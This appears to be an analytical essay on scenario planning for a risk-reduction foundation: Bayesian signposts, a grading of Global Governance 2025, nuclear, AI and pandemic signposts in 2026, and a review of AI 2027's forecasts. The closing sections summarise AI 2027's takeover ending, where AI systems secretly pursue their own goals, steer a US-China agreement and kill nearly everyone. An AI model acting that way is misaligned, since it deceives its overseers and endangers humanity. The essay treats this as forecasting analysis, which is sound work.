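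The date matters because an event with no deadline can always still happen. Naming the event in advance matters because people are poor judges of which news is important. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million US State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they reported.

The event must also be more likely under one scenario than under another. "The Security Council's permanent members will still have their vetoes in 2030" is clear and dated, but it is almost certain in every scenario, so it would not help the foundation judge between them.

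### An update with invented numbers

Suppose the foundation gives integration a weight of 5 per cent, muddling through 60 and fragmentation 35. It thinks the nuclear treaty has a 60 per cent chance of being in force by the end of 2030 if the world is integrating, 20 per cent if it is muddling through and 5 per cent if it is fragmenting.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the event under one scenario divided by its chance under another. For integration against fragmentation, it is 60/5, or 12, so if the treaty comes into force, the odds move from 1:7 to 12:7. For integration against muddling through, the ratio is only 3, so the odds move from 1:12 to 1:4.

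| Scenario | Weight now | Chance of the treaty | Weight if it is in force | Weight if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 5% | 60% | 18% | 2% |
| Muddling through | 60% | 20% | 72% | 58% |
| Fragmentation | 35% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

Even after a treaty that strongly favours integration, muddling through remains by far the most likely scenario, because its initial probability was so much higher. The absence of a treaty changes the probabilities little, since the foundation gave a treaty only a 17 per cent chance.

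A signpost is worth tracking only if it could change a decision, and this one would still settle one. On the invented figures for the foundation's three projects, food reserves and safety research are tied at today's weights, each removing 1.35 percentage points of risk on average. Safety research would lead by 1.54 points to 1.10 with the treaty in force, and food reserves would lead by 1.40 to 1.31 without it.

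The likelihoods are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the treaty had only a 30 per cent chance under integration, its arrival would raise integration's weight to about 10 per cent instead of 18. Treating related events as independent can also overstate the evidence. Three independent signposts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27, but if all three followed from a single summit, the right figure would be much closer to 3.

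### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose attaching a cluster of short-term questions to each scenario and asking skilled forecasters to estimate probabilities and revise them as news arrives. If the forecasts in a cluster start moving the same way, planners get a warning before any of the events has occurred, whereas an ordinary signpost gives no information until it happens or its deadline passes.

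Scoblic and Tetlock use the example of RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. They also ask whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa. They vary the questions so that one vivid event cannot dominate the assessment. They also favour questions that could disprove a scenario, because people who have imagined a future tend to see signs of it.

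China did not take Taiwan, and its economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023. These answers are weak evidence about 2050, because few people expected either event and China could become dominant without them. A useful question has an answer that is in doubt. For its scenario of hostile powers that still cooperate on one or two dangers, the foundation could ask whether Washington and Beijing will both confirm by the end of 2027 that they have used their new channel for AI incidents. It could also ask whether Russia and the United States will still be notifying each other of long-range missile tests a year later.

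A foundation whose questions cover both diplomacy and technology should probably not rely on one kind of forecaster for all of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

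Scoblic and Tetlock may be too pessimistic in saying that even the best forecasters' answers become hard to tell from random guesses three to five years ahead. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock's earlier study of experts had no data directly on this limit, and accuracy fell at different rates depending on the region, period and subject. His later results on the spread of nuclear weapons showed some skill even at 25 years.

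Forecasters can learn by 2031 whether they were right about a treaty in 2030, but that doesn't test a claim about centuries. Whether the treaty makes binding world institutions in 2200 more likely can't be checked, because only one history will happen and nobody now alive will see the result.

Near-term evidence is also less useful for judging scenarios set further in the future. Suppose there are three families of scenarios, and from one 25-year period to the next the world has a 70 per cent chance of staying in the same family and a 15 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. Someone who knew today's family for certain could give it a 39 per cent chance of being the family in a century and a 34 per cent chance in two centuries, compared with 33 per cent for someone who knew nothing. The exception is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once reached. For the far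 set of scenarios, the events most worth watching are therefore those that could permanently close off a future, such as one government gaining the means to disarm all the others.

### The record of *Global Governance 2025*

The fifteen-year horizon of *Global Governance 2025* has passed. The grades below show how well the conditions stated for each scenario match events up to the end of 2025.

| Subject | What happened | Barely keeping afloat | Fragmentation | Concert of Europe redux | Conflict trumps cooperation |
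|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Sharp US tariff rises; WTO appeals disabled; new agreements among other states | Partly | Partly | No | Not stated |
| UN reform | Security Council's permanent members and vetoes unchanged | Yes | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Great-power relations | Russia's invasion of Ukraine; rivalry between the US and China | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Pandemic response | Hoarding in 2020; a WHO agreement in 2025, without the US | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

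"Barely keeping afloat" scores slightly higher than the other scenarios, and the drafters had called it the most likely for the first several years. But another reader could change half of these grades, because the conditions have no thresholds. For example, the EU Institute for Security Studies edition describes globalisation as slowing "significantly" under "Fragmentation", without giving a figure. The drafters also called "Barely keeping afloat" unsustainable, so either its survival or its collapse would have matched something they wrote.

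Another reason a partial match is weak evidence of foresight is that a set of several scenarios will usually produce one. Suppose drafters with no foresight write four scenarios, each making four independent claims that have an even chance of coming true. Any one scenario has a 31 per cent chance of getting at least three claims right, and there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of the four will do so.

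A fair test compares the scenarios with a simple forecast that the past will continue. In 2010, someone could have predicted that the Security Council would not be reformed because it had not been reformed in the previous forty-five years, and would have been as right as two of the scenarios. To show foresight, the drafters would have had to outperform that kind of forecast on something that did change.

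The scenarios did not match the largest changes. They included infectious disease among the world's threats, but none of the four scenario summaries mentions a pandemic. In "Barely keeping afloat", Russia opens up to Western technology, and experts consulted in Moscow thought Russia, Europe and the United States could grow much closer. Within four years Russia had annexed Crimea. In the same scenario, Western states carry a disproportionate share of the work, but the United States actually became the member most ready to leave.

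The concert scenario shows how far a detailed story can diverge from events. In it, the price of oil passes $300 a barrel in 2018, and the fright leads to joint action on supply. A binding agreement to halve emissions by 2045 follows in 2020, and at a press conference in November 2025 world leaders celebrate a new International Energy Organisation in Delhi. None of this happened. The pandemic of 2020 was a severe global shock, but it led to some reform at the WHO and no concert of powers. This is modest evidence against the idea that a big enough fright will unite governments.

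### The three scenarios in late 2026

Nuclear arms control looks most like fragmentation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. At the time, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor. An analyst could reasonably have called that muddling through. By December no negotiations were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the old limits, and his secretary of state wanted a new kind of arms control that included China. China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

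On 19 November, the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and issued a joint "declaration toward peace". They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and pledged to advance reform of the United Nations. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable, announced no arms-control talks and left out the fighting in Ukraine and Iran. Putin himself described the declaration's aims as unambitious.

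This event fits two opposite scenarios. It could be the start of a concert of great powers, since the three largest nuclear powers had never held such a meeting and put both nuclear risk and UN reform on their agenda. Or the great powers could be dismantling shared rules together. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, reads it this second way, as three leaders agreeing that courts, treaty limits and countries without a veto should not constrain them.

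Both readings are possible because governments give up little by signing a vague declaration in any scenario. If the declaration had a 30 per cent chance under integration and a 20 per cent chance under fragmentation, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The precedents are not encouraging. The same three powers, with Britain and France, made a similar statement in January 2022 that went further on disarmament, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The Arms Control Association says the five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. A date for talks, or a freeze on the number of missiles and bombers, would be much better evidence of integration, because a government that expected a confrontation would be reluctant to agree to either.

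The evidence on AI is mixed. In September the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel, but analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) did not expect the Shenzhen meeting to change much in the two countries' dispute over the technology. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November, after Washington tightened rules meant to keep Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. China's rare-earth controls of 2025 similarly used trade restrictions against a rival.

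Export controls are an obvious sign of separating blocs, but they could also become a tool of integration, because governments that wanted to enforce a joint limit on AI would need to know where the chips are. Whether Washington ever offers to relax the controls in return for inspections would help show which is happening. An American law giving the government power to block dangerous AI systems would be similarly ambiguous, since it might be the domestic half of an international agreement or might only regulate companies while the race between countries continued. Calls from researchers to pause or pace AI development are weaker evidence still, because people can call for restraint in any scenario and may do so most loudly when governments are not exercising any.

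Pandemic cooperation is closer to muddling through. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the difficult question of how to share pathogen samples, and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. Sixty states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The UN itself has changed little, and Mineur and colleagues describe political gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding across the main institutions. They support a coalition that wants to reform the UN Charter under its Article 109. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Security Council members can call a review conference without a veto, although the permanent members could still refuse to ratify the changes.

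| Subject | Closest family in late 2026 | A signpost that would change the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fragmentation | The US and Russia resume exchanging data on their arsenals by the end of 2028 |
| AI | Mixed | The US and China accept the same limit on AI development, with outside checks, by the end of 2030 |
| Pandemics | Muddling through | The WHO agreement and its annex are in force, with China a party, by the end of 2029 |
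| United Nations | Muddling through | Members vote to hold a Charter review conference by the end of 2030 |

An analyst choosing one family for the whole world would probably pick muddling through, but one of the first two rows may bear most directly on extinction risk this decade.

### "AI 2027" as scenario and forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, AI systems learn to do all the coding at a leading American company in early 2027, then take over its research, and within about a year far exceed human ability. China steals the company's model. In one ending the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and humanity survives.

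One of its writers, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and knew that the details made it less likely. They put the probability of the AI developing the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem, because it would have left out very strange events. If such an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, there is a 52 per cent chance of at least one in two years. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events. The team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were.

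Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that implied the writers were sure of the date, or that compared their old modal year with a newer median. The modal year is the most likely one, and the median is the date by which the total chance reaches 50 per cent. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in each of the next two years and smaller chances in every year after that, the mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. A journalist who compares the two will report a delay of nearly three years even though the forecaster has not changed their mind.

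The writers did change their minds, and published each revision. These are the median dates that Lifland and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave for artificial general intelligence:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as work on the story began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

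*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. The best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent against a predicted 85, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. They could grade the scenario only because it included dated numbers, which *Global Governance 2025* mostly did not.

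By April 2026 their forecasts were getting earlier again, and in November they moved much earlier. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

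Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. If a rival model had put it at 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be more than 10 to 1 against theirs. They looked for the fault without reaching a firm conclusion, but published the miss along with the new forecast, so readers can judge how much to trust the next one. The scenario would have seemed late to someone who checked only the 2025 benchmarks and early to someone who checked only the speed of research in November 2026.

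The most useful detail for anyone funding governance work is that the United States and China reach an agreement on AI in both endings. In the ending where nearly everyone dies, the AI systems on both sides are secretly pursuing goals of their own, and the agreement serves those goals. In the other, only the American systems are safe. News of an American–Chinese deal would therefore be almost no help in telling which ending was coming. A better indicator would be whether, before signing, the two governments had a reliable way to check what their own systems were trying to do.
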